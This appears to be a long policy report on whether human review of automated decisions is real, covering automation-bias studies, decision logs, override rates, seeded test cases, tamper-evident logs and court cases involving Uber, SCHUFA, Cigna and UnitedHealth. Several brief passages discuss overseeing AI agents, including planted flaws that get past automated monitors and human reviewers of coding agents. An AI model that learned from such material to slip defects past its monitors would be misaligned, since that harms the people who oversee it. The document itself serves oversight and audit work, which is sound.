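| Answering a food-stamp question with a chatbot's suggestion (Gosciak and colleagues) | 37 seconds taken (median) | Five facts about a client and one multiple-choice question |
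| Diagnosing a written case with a language model (2024 trial) | 519 seconds taken on average | A patient's history and test results |
| Diagnosing a written case without one (2024 trial) | 565 seconds taken on average | The same |

A caseworker can answer about two multiple-choice questions in 84 seconds, and unaided caseworkers got half of such questions wrong. Diagnosing a patient is harder than checking most claims, so a claim may need less than 519 seconds (about nine minutes). But if a careful review did take that long, the agency would need 25 caseworkers instead of four. Its current four could review 194 claims a day, about a sixth of the total.

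The agency could have its four reviewers spend 30 seconds on each of 900 simple claims, which would leave just over four minutes for each of the other 300. This is sensible if something reliable separates the simple claims from the rest. If the model does the sorting, a claim that it gets wrong with high confidence will get only 30 seconds of review. In Los Angeles, wrong suggestions also did the most damage on easy questions.

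More time alone doesn't ensure that reviewers catch mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, time pressure didn't change how often experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice, although it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. A minimum review time per claim would prevent the most obvious rubber-stamping, but a caseworker could still spend that time looking for reasons to agree with the machine.

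### Remedies and where they failed

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's. The pathologists did this when they estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, and they could revise their answer after seeing the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected an error, but 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent of all assessments.

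That is low next to the mammography results, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Judging first may also make reviewers more stubborn, since participants in the West Point study also answered first and then rejected a great deal of correct advice. It also removes most of the time saved by using a model, because the caseworker has to work through the whole claim. An agency that rented a model to manage with four caseworkers is unlikely to choose this approach.

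Training has had mixed results. The Pakistani physicians had completed 20 hours of it, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without solving the problem. The EDPS cites research in which seeing a system fail during training reduced automation bias. The Colorado social workers received training closer to this kind.

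A plain warning seems to help less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes clinicians who followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. This is awkward for the EU AI Act, which addresses automation bias mainly by making overseers aware of it.

Explanations look more promising in theory, because a reviewer who can see the system's reasons can check for bad ones. In one imaging study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, junior radiologists showed automation bias in 41.7 per cent of the cases that the researchers had manipulated. Heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI cut that rate to 20.0 per cent.

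Other studies found that explanations helped little or not at all. Clinicians who saw systematically biased predictions were 61.7 per cent accurate without explanations and 63.9 per cent with them, an insignificant difference, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's written reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that explanations pointing to a specific part of the image made doctors trust the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation probably helps when the reviewer can check it against something, and otherwise mostly makes the answer more persuasive.

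Showing the system's uncertainty has a similar weakness. A confidence score could help a caseworker choose which claims to spend four minutes on, and the EDPS recommends providing one. But it can't help with errors the model makes confidently. Gosciak and colleagues add that such scores may raise trust without improving accuracy when people and the model tend to make the same mistakes. People may also combine the numbers badly with what they already know. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the image.

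Reviewing only a random sample would give the agency's caseworkers more time for each claim. They could review 194 claims a day and spend nearly nine minutes on each. If the model was wrong on 5 per cent of claims, they would see about ten errors a day, which is enough to reveal a common fault. A fault that affected one claim in 500 would harm two or three claimants a day but appear in the sample only about one day in three. The other 1,006 claims would get no human review, so the agency could no longer say that a human reviews every claim. The EDPS also warns that sampling usually happens after the decision has taken effect, by which time a claimant may have missed a rent payment.

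A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, particularly if neither sees the other's answer. But with the same four caseworkers, reviewing every claim twice would leave 42 seconds per review.

The hiring and lending professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. A caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal normally learns of the mistake only if the claimant appeals and someone passes on the result. Airport X-ray software provides feedback by occasionally inserting a fake weapon into the image of a bag and telling the screener at once whether they spotted it.

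## What can an inspector learn from the records of human review?

The airport software that inserts fake weapons also counts how many each screener misses. A benefits agency usually has no such count, so an inspector has to begin with its decision log. Even without access to the model, the inspector can use a good log to show that review didn't take place, though the log is much weaker evidence that it did.

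### What belongs in the log

When a caseworker refuses a claim, a log that holds only a name, a decision and a time supports little beyond the agency's assertion that a person acted. A fuller log would include the following items, all from the agency's own software and files.

| Item | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation, its time and the model's version | What the caseworker was responding to | Whether the recommendation was right |
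| Order of viewing | Whether the caseworker recorded a view before seeing the recommendation | Whether that first view was careful |
| Time spent | Whether there was enough time to read the file | Whether the caseworker was reading |
| Files opened | Whether the caseworker looked at any evidence beyond the output | Whether they understood it |
| Reasons given | Which facts the caseworker relied on | Whether they found the reasons before or after deciding |
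| Overrides, and what happened next | Whether caseworkers use their authority and the payment system obeys them | Whether the overrides were right |
| Result of any appeal | Errors that claimants noticed and contested | Errors in every other claim |

If reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the model's, the records can show how often they defer to it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, suggests measuring how many decisions have a judgment recorded before the machine's, and how often the two differ. If a caseworker's first view differs from the model's on 12 per cent of claims but the final decision differs on only 1 per cent, the caseworker gave way nearly every time they disagreed. They may have been right to give way, but the inspector can identify those claims and read them to check.

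An inspector can learn most from the list of opened files by comparing it with a list of what the agency sent to the model. The AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider whether other information matters. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, when a person could see that the worker had a dentist's appointment. Comparing the lists can show whether the benefits caseworkers ever look beyond what the model has already processed.

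An inspector can easily work out the time available for each review without a log, as with the benefits agency's 84 seconds per claim. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices that less time leads to weaker review. Examiners there get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

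An inspector can easily test written reasons for copying by searching the log for identical sentences. A reason such as "income exceeds threshold" could fit thousands of claims. The inspector can also check a few reasons that fit only one claim, such as "the £640 deposit on 3 May is a returned tenancy deposit", against the claimants' documents.

The log should also cover what happens after a decision. If a caseworker reversed a refusal, payment records should show that the agency paid out soon afterwards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends logging practice drills for stopping the whole system and how long each halt takes.

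### Two agencies with the same override rate

The override rate is the easiest figure to extract from a log and probably the easiest to misread. It depends on three things: how often the machine is wrong (*e*), what share of its errors the reviewers catch (*d*), and what share of its correct outputs they wrongly change (*f*). The override rate *r* is then

*r = e·d + (1 − e)·f*

The first term is the rate of useful overrides and the second is the rate of harmful ones. Suppose one agency has an accurate model and careful caseworkers, with *e* = 2 per cent, *d* = 95 per cent and *f* = 0.1 per cent. Another has a poor model and careless caseworkers, with *e* = 20 per cent, *d* = 8 per cent and *f* = 0.5 per cent. Both agencies have an override rate of 2.0 per cent.

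| Out of 1,200 claims a day | Accurate model, careful caseworkers | Poor model, careless caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 24 | 240 |
| Errors caught | 23 | 19 |
| Correct recommendations changed | 1 | 5 |
| Total overrides | 24 | 24 |
| Errors that reach claimants | 1 | 221 |

Uncaught machine errors make up 0.1 per cent of decisions at the first agency and 18.4 per cent at the second. The second agency's managers may not realise they have a problem because, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, institutions see only the errors that someone detects. They see 19 errors a day, fewer than the first agency's managers see, and could conclude that their model is the better one.

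A very low override rate does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, and treats the figure as a reason to ask further questions. Even a reviewer who never changes anything may be doing the job properly. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing, because the drafts contained no errors. The reviewer was an AI model, but a diligent person would also have made no corrections.

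### Poland's 0.58 per cent

In Poland's scheme for profiling the unemployed, counsellors changed the algorithm's result in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to labour ministry figures from 2015 reported in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). Some managers discouraged overrides. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the profiling tool as a simple, rule-based algorithm. About a third of jobseekers were placed in the lowest of its three groups and lost access to most forms of help.

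An inspector could infer from this that overrides were rare. They could also rule out that this was because hardly any counsellors knew about the option, since 49.3 per cent had used it at least once. By the formula, if the tool misclassified 10 per cent of jobseekers, counsellors corrected at most 5.8 per cent of its mistakes. If it misclassified only 0.6 per cent, they might have corrected nearly all of them.

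The rate doesn't help in choosing between these, and it doesn't show that counsellors agreed with the tool. In the government's evaluation, reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the system relied on unreliable data and a misapplied psychometric model. It also isn't clear what a correct classification would have been, since "employment potential" has no obvious true value to compare a score with.

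The software discouraged counsellors from disagreeing. They had to type a justification for each change, and a highlighted warning reminded them that the system registered all changes. They were also short of time, since interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, which left about 20 seconds for each question. A decision log that records only disagreement discourages it. The benefits agency could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons for a random share of approvals, so that agreeing isn't always quicker.

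The Polish rate also missed much of the counsellors' influence. They entered the answers to 16 of the tool's 24 questions, and the set answers often didn't fit. When a jobseeker was homeless, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" as the obstacle to finding work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska call such judgments invisible to the computer system. A counsellor could change someone's group by choosing a different answer, and the log would show no override. A useful log therefore has to record who entered or edited the inputs, and whether anyone ran the model again afterwards.

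### Deciding a sample again

An inspector can tell the two imaginary agencies apart by drawing claims at random and having a qualified person decide them again. This person should see the claimant's file but not the model's recommendation or the caseworker's decision. The inspector can then compare the new decisions with the log to estimate how often the model's recommendation was wrong and how often the final decision was.

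A sample of fifty claims from each agency would be enough here. The inspector would expect to find about nine wrong decisions at the careless agency and probably none at the careful one. The chance that the careless agency's sample would contain no wrong decisions is less than one in ten thousand.

Confirming that an agency's error rate is low takes more work than exposing a high one. *Counting the Bandages* gives the rule of thumb that an auditor needs about 3/*q* checks, with no errors found, to support the conclusion that the error rate is below *q*. For an error rate below 1 per cent, the auditor would have to check 300 claims without finding an error, which would take 45 hours at nine minutes each. A regulator could manage that, but would not want to repeat it every month at every agency.

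The second decision may not be the right one. Two careful people may disagree about whether a claimant's back pain prevents them from working. If experts disagree on 5 per cent of such claims, the inspector can't use one expert's answers to show that an agency's error rate is 1 per cent. A third person could settle the disagreements, or the inspector could count only clear errors, such as a misread payslip. Everyone works from the same file, so they will all miss an error that the file doesn't reveal.

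An inspector also learns little about the reviewers from a random sample when the model makes few errors. Two hundred claims from the careful agency would contain only about four machine errors, and the reviewers could catch all four by luck. To measure the catch rate efficiently, the inspector has to insert known errors into the claims under review.

### Planting errors

Seeded test cases are claims planted with a recommendation known to be wrong. At the benefits agency, an inspector could take an old claim that a tribunal had decided in the claimant's favour, change the name and dates, and attach a recommendation to refuse. Because the inspector writes the recommendation, the model never processes the claim. The agency's software would have to intercept the result so that no payment or letter went out.

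Suppose the inspector plants 30 such claims over a month and the caseworkers catch 24. The catch rate is 80 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 63 to 90 per cent. This still excludes both the careless agency's 8 per cent and the careful agency's 95 per cent. With 120 planted claims and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 72 and 86 per cent.

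An inspector can learn much less about any one caseworker from the 30 results. Someone who caught six out of eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 41 to 93 per cent, so disciplining them on that evidence would be unfair.

By combining the results from seeds with the override rate, an inspector can calculate the maximum share of decisions that contain an uncaught machine error, without measuring the model's accuracy. Useful overrides can't outnumber all overrides, so *e·d* can't exceed *r*, and the share of uncaught errors can't exceed *r*(1 − *d*)/*d*. With an override rate of 2 per cent and a catch rate of 80 per cent, this limit is 0.5 per cent of decisions. At the bottom of the interval, with a catch rate of 63 per cent, it is about 1.2 per cent. For the careless agency it is 23 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring.

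The ceiling holds only if caseworkers catch real errors as often as planted ones. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate detection. Inspectors tend to plant provable errors, while the model may make subtler ones that nobody has noticed yet. Planted errors based on past appeals are more realistic than invented ones, but they still represent only errors that a claimant found.

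The queue should also contain test claims with correct recommendations, because a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. A caseworker who overrides only 2 per cent of claims can't be rejecting everything, but one who becomes suspicious during a test might reject more than usual. The inspector would see this in the number of correct test recommendations the caseworker rejected.

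If software decides which claims get a long review, seeded test claims should be added before the sorting, so that the test covers claims that get only 30 seconds of review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for companies that use AI to monitor their own AI agents: the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

Interviews and activity logs can't show whether reviewers catch errors, but seeds (deliberately planted defects) can. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with AI agents, distinguishes between how well people think they checked the work, what they visibly did to check it, and whether they fixed a planted defect. These three can differ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. A log would have shown plenty of activity,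 and the participants were confident, but they missed defects that produced no visible symptom because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded tests, called threat image projection, for decades. Fake weapons appear in the scans of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

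Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether these scores reflect screeners' ability to detect real threats. They analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score, so seeded tests seem to predict performance on the real task.

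The scores overstated the screeners' performance, though. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the projected items. Buser and colleagues caution against expecting a screener who scores 90 per cent to find 90 per cent of actual threats.

They also worked out how many images are needed to assess an individual fairly. With about 100 images per person, roughly 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 80 per cent if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and this took 214 images on average. If seeds made up 2 per cent of the benefits agency's queue, there would be 24 a day, or six per caseworker. Each caseworker would see 100 seeds in 17 working days and 214 in 36, which would give the same reliability if the airport figures carried over.

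Scores rose over the four years, and as most screeners approached the maximum, it became harder to tell them apart. They may have improved or learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of its images each year, so many stayed in use for a long time.

Some images are recognisable for simpler reasons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34 per cent of the images appeared to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would leave it. The rate was 8 per cent when the software projected the weapon into a bag and 65 per cent when it used loose items in a tray. The equivalent at the benefits agency would be a planted claim with no phone number, a strange reference code or a payslip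 from an unknown employer.

British authorities oversee the test material rather than leaving it to the airports. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the image sets approved for British equipment. The technology company QinetiQ checks their quality for the authorities, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. A regulator of human review could copy this arrangement. If the benefits agency wrote its own seeds and marked its own results, it would have an interest in making the seeds easy.

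### How an agency could fake a good record

Once inspectors rely on a measure, the people they inspect will learn to produce it. If a rule requires four minutes per claim, a caseworker can open the claim and do something else until the time is up. An inspector can check whether review time varies with the length of the file, since a caseworker who spends exactly four minutes on both a two-page claim and a sixty-page one is probably timing the review to meet the rule. Scrolling and page changes are better evidence of review than an open window, although a script can imitate them. Idle time doesn't help anyone catch a seeded error, so a long average review time combined with a low catch rate would be particularly suspicious.

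Managers could also meet an expected override rate by telling staff to reject a few recommendations each week. The easiest way to do that harmlessly is to correct the wording of a letter and leave the refusal in place. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and AI agents, includes a field that shows whether a reviewer kept the agent's underlying decision and refined the explanation, or replaced the decision. An inspector should count only the replacements, look for clusters of them just before reporting deadlines, and include some in the sample of cases to be independently decided again. If most of the sampled replacements are wrong or trivial, the agency is either staging its overrides or reviewing badly.

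It is harder to stop caseworkers from recognising seeded claims. Telling a caseworker at once that they missed a planted error helps them learn, but it also reveals that the claim was a test, and caseworkers talk to each other. One solution is to keep two sets of seeded claims. The agency could use the first for training, with immediate feedback. The inspector could hold the second, use each claim once and release results only for the group.

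Altering the log afterwards is a cruder method, and software can expose it. For each entry, the system computes a short digital fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes a review time from 4 seconds to 240, that entry no longer matches its fingerprint, and correcting the fingerprint breaks the link to the next entry. The agency could still rebuild the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to the inspector every evening. The inspector can then detect any later change to that day's entries.

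A tamper-evident log can still contain entries that were false when they were written. If the software writes "file opened" whenever a claim appears on the screen, the entry doesn't show that the caseworker opened the file. The inspector needs to watch caseworkers process a few claims and compare what happened with what the log recorded. Records kept for other purposes also help. The developer's invoices may show how many claims the agency sent to the model, and staff rosters show whether the named caseworker was at work on the day of a recorded review.

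An agency that knows the date of an inspection can bring in extra staff and slow the queue. Unannounced visits reduce this problem, and sampling past claims nearly removes it. If the inspector already holds the fingerprints for March, they can pick 50 claim numbers in June and ask for the complete records. By then the agency can't change how long a caseworker spent on each claim. Seeds should arrive throughout the year, so that the only way to prepare for them is to review every claim properly.

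### When does skipping review pay?

An agency saves money by not reviewing properly. If careful review needs 25 caseworkers at €40,000 a year each and the agency employs only four, it saves 21 salaries, or €840,000 a year. In purely financial terms, skipping review pays if the saving is greater than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose a regulator inspects one agency in five each year and can prove empty review in a quarter of the cases where it exists. The chance of a penalty is then 5 per cent, and the fine would have to exceed €16.8 million to remove the incentive. If seeded tests and good logs made proof almost certain, the chance would rise to 20 per cent and a fine of €4.2 million would be enough. Better evidence can therefore deter as well as a much larger fine, and courts are more likely to accept it. South Korea's maximum fine of about US$20,000 is less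 than one caseworker's salary and wouldn't offset the saving even if the regulator caught every violation.

This calculation leaves out reputation, compensation claims and the consciences of those in charge, all of which may matter more than the fine. It also works poorly for public agencies, because fining a government department mostly moves public money around. An order to decide the affected claims again might deter agencies more, because redoing a year's claims at nine minutes each would take about 25 caseworkers a full year, more labour than the agency saved.

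*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a formal model of penalties and effective human oversight, shouldn't be used to set fines. The penalties in it are sums that an AI provider promises a client by contract, and its main question is how large a sum courts will enforce. It has no inspectors or regulatory fines. Its key quantities are calibrated rather than estimated from data, and its author, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has yet recognised the legal interest on which the model depends. The proof checker Lean has verified part of the mathematics, but this can't show that courts behave as the model assumes.

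One relationship in the paper does carry over to the agency's case. For a client to be fully compensated on average, the promised sum must equal the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If the client can prove the failure only half the time, the sum must be twice the loss. The paper's claim that a regulator can verify oversight capability no better than a client can seems too pessimistic, because a regulator can plant errors in the queue, which a client usually can't do.

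The paper also notes, citing earlier legal scholarship, that such a simple multiplier works only if the chance of a penalty doesn't depend on the circumstances. In human review that chance does depend on them, because the agency keeps most of the evidence. An agency with a detailed log is easier to catch than one that records only names and dates, so a fine based on the average chance of proof would reward bad record-keeping. A law can correct this by counting missing records against whoever should have kept them. Colorado's presumption partly does this, since an employer with no evidence of its manager's review has little to rebut it with.

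## What have courts and regulators established without examining the model?

Uber lost a case in Amsterdam in April 2023 largely because it couldn't show what its human reviewers had done. Four drivers sued after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its software had detected possible fraud by applying dozens of rules, and two members of its operational risk team had then made the final decision. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, internal protocols required those employees to consider facts beyond those the software provided.

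### Two reviewers who left no trace

Uber's formal review procedure required the two employees to agree before the company deactivated a driver, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling in the case. The lower court accepted this as human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, and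 therefore treated the three decisions as solely automated.

Nobody inspected the fraud software, and the court didn't need to know whether it had flagged the right people. The ruling doesn't establish that the three drivers were innocent.

The drivers won the right to have Uber disclose the factors behind its decisions and their relative weight at an aggregate level, according to the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court held that Uber could protect them by giving partial information, so withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate.

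In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber still hadn't complied with the order to give two drivers that information and owed them €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 accruing each day. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, the union that backed the drivers, Uber had supplied more detail only about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. Six months after proving that the review was empty, the drivers still knew little about the software.

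### The driver who got an interview

The fourth driver lost. Uber said its staff had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed it. The court found that this made real human involvement sufficiently plausible.

An interview is better evidence than a protocol because the driver was there and could have denied that it happened. The benefits agency could produce similar evidence if its caseworkers phoned claimants before refusing them. But the court accepted the interview on little evidence. BDK Advokati's account mentions no inquiry into how long the interview lasted, whether the interviewer could overrule the software, or whether anything the driver said could have changed the result.

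Because of this finding, the court also denied the fourth driver an explanation of the software. Metikoš explains that the court limited the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. A company can therefore keep its algorithm private if it convinces a court that a person took part in the decision. Metikoš prefers the broader reading of Austria's data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision wasn't fully automated. That reading seems better for human review, because a person who suspects that a reviewer copied the machine's output needs to know what that output was.

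### An €825 million fine, under appeal

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber over decisions in which it found no human reviewer. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them.

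The first evidence was complaints from 171 French drivers. An investigator can determine whether a person reviewed the software's flag before an account was blocked by tracing how accounts were blocked. The regulators' public summaries don't describe any examination of the software's internals.

Uber has stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The company has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling.

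The fine equals about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. That is large enough to deter other companies if it is upheld. But the drivers' complaint reached the French regulator in 2020, so a driver who lost an account that year waited six years for a decision that still isn't final.

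In a newer lawsuit that goes beyond deactivations, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber also sets drivers' pay and allocates rides by solely automated decisions. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, cites a provisional estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. The figures come from trip records that drivers obtained through data requests, so outsiders could estimate the losses without access to the algorithm. The figures are still allegations, and a fall in earnings doesn't show whether a person set the pay.

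### Foodinho's riders

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024. Foodinho runs the Glovo food delivery app in Italy. The Garante had opened its investigation after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 and the company sent an automatic message deactivating the rider's account.

The Garante found that Foodinho had unlawfully processed the data of more than 35,000 riders. Its platform assigned orders and scored riders for access to shifts, but Foodinho hadn't given them a proper way to reach a person, express their view and contest a decision. The Garante ordered the company to make this processing lawful and banned it from using facial recognition to verify riders' identity.

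The Garante inspected the company and studied how its platform worked, so it had more access than the Amsterdam court, but its finding about human intervention didn't depend on a model's weights. An investigator can tell from the app, the company's messages and its procedures that a rider has nobody to appeal to. Foodinho could challenge the decision in court, and its dispute over an earlier fine of €2.6 million had reached Italy's highest court in 2023.

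### When a score is the decision

Uber ran both the software and the review. But in lending, one company often produces a score and another decides how to use it, so each can say the other is responsible.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what information it held on her. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also said that its customers made the decisions.

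The German court hearing OQ's case saw a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything. The bank couldn't explain it either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The fact that mattered most, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The judges didn't inspect the formula used by SCHUFA, the German credit agency, and it remained secret throughout.

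The judgment makes the bank's behaviour the main evidence. An inspector could take 1,000 applicants with low scores from the bank's files and count the refusals. If the bank refused 990, it seems to draw strongly on the score, whereas 600 refusals would suggest that loan officers often found reasons to lend anyway. The count isn't conclusive, because people with low scores may also have low incomes, and a careful officer might have refused them without seeing a score. Comparing applicants in the same files who had similar incomes and debts but different scores would help separate the two explanations.

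German courts have since disagreed about how much proof they need. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that in March 2025 the Bamberg Regional Court used letters from banks and the way SCHUFA sold its scores to infer that the score was a clearly determining factor. The court accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal. A Munich court dismissed a similar claim that year. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, a company needn't explain a scoring algorithm's logic where no automated decision exists, and it can also plead trade secrecy.

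In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had sent OQ's case to Luxembourg, ruled that SCHUFA had to give a consumer an individual explanation of their 85.96 per cent score. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA's generic description wasn't enough. In these cases, any right to learn how SCHUFA calculated a score depends on evidence about how banks use it.

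The same reasoning could apply to the benefits agency. If it refuses nearly every claim that the model recommends refusing, the recommendation might count as the decision, even though a caseworker signs the refusal. Responsibility would probably stay with the agency rather than the foreign developer, because a company that rents out a model usually processes claims on the agency's instructions, whereas SCHUFA scores people on its own account.

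### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The best-known figures on hurried review come from a March 2023 report by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. It described PxDx, a system the American health insurer Cigna used to compare treatments with a list of approved diagnoses. When the two didn't match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor for refusal. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described approving refusals in batches of 50.

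The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the 300,000 claims, or 100 hours in total, so they could have reviewed only a small share carefully. Spending two minutes each on 1 per cent of the claims would have taken all 100 hours and left no time for the other 297,000.

The journalists also reported that one doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month. In a month of 160 working hours, that allows at most about 9.6 seconds per claim.

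Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that it ran after treatment, so nobody went without care. Both points may be true, but neither establishes whether a doctor reviewed the claim. A patient billed for a blood test has still lost money because of a decision made in a doctor's name.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. In March 2025 the court let part of the case continue, including an argument that the insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. The court considered only whether the patients would have a legal case if their allegations were true. It relied on the wording of the plans and the alleged review process, so nobody had to examine PxDx.

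### UnitedHealth and the length of a stay

The lawsuit over nH Predict concerns whether the tool or a person had authority over coverage decisions. The tool predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used these predictions to cut off payment against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care planning and doesn't make coverage decisions.

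STAT, a health news site, reported that managers at UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth had told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. If that target applied to each stay, a reviewer could change a predicted 20-day stay by less than five hours. Such a target would be strong evidence that reviewers lacked real authority, even if their job descriptions granted it.

The complaint also says that about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed. It presents this as the tool's error rate, but the figure covers only refusals that patients appealed, and the complaint estimates that roughly 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that means 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals suggest that many of those 200 refusals were wrong, but they are almost no evidence about the other 99,800, where patients may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal.

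In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. The policy documents described clinical staff and physicians as making the decisions and didn't mention AI. The central issue is therefore who made the decisions, so the families could win even if every prediction was accurate.

That issue also affects what evidence UnitedHealth has to hand over. In 2025, the court refused to limit the first stage of disclosure as narrowly as the company wanted. In 2026, it reportedly ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal documents on its policies for these claims and on how it used nH Predict. Those documents could show whether staff had to follow the predictions. The court had not decided that question when it made these orders, and none of its rulings had relied on an inspection of the model.

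### Houston's unverifiable teachers

Secrecy can also work against an organisation that relies on it. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results, and used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS, the software company that ran the system, kept the method confidential. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014.

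In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' main claim go to trial. Under the US Constitution, a public employer must give employees a fair chance to contest the loss of a protected job. The judge reasoned that teachers couldn't do that if they had no way to check their scores. The district didn't audit the scores, and it had told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results.

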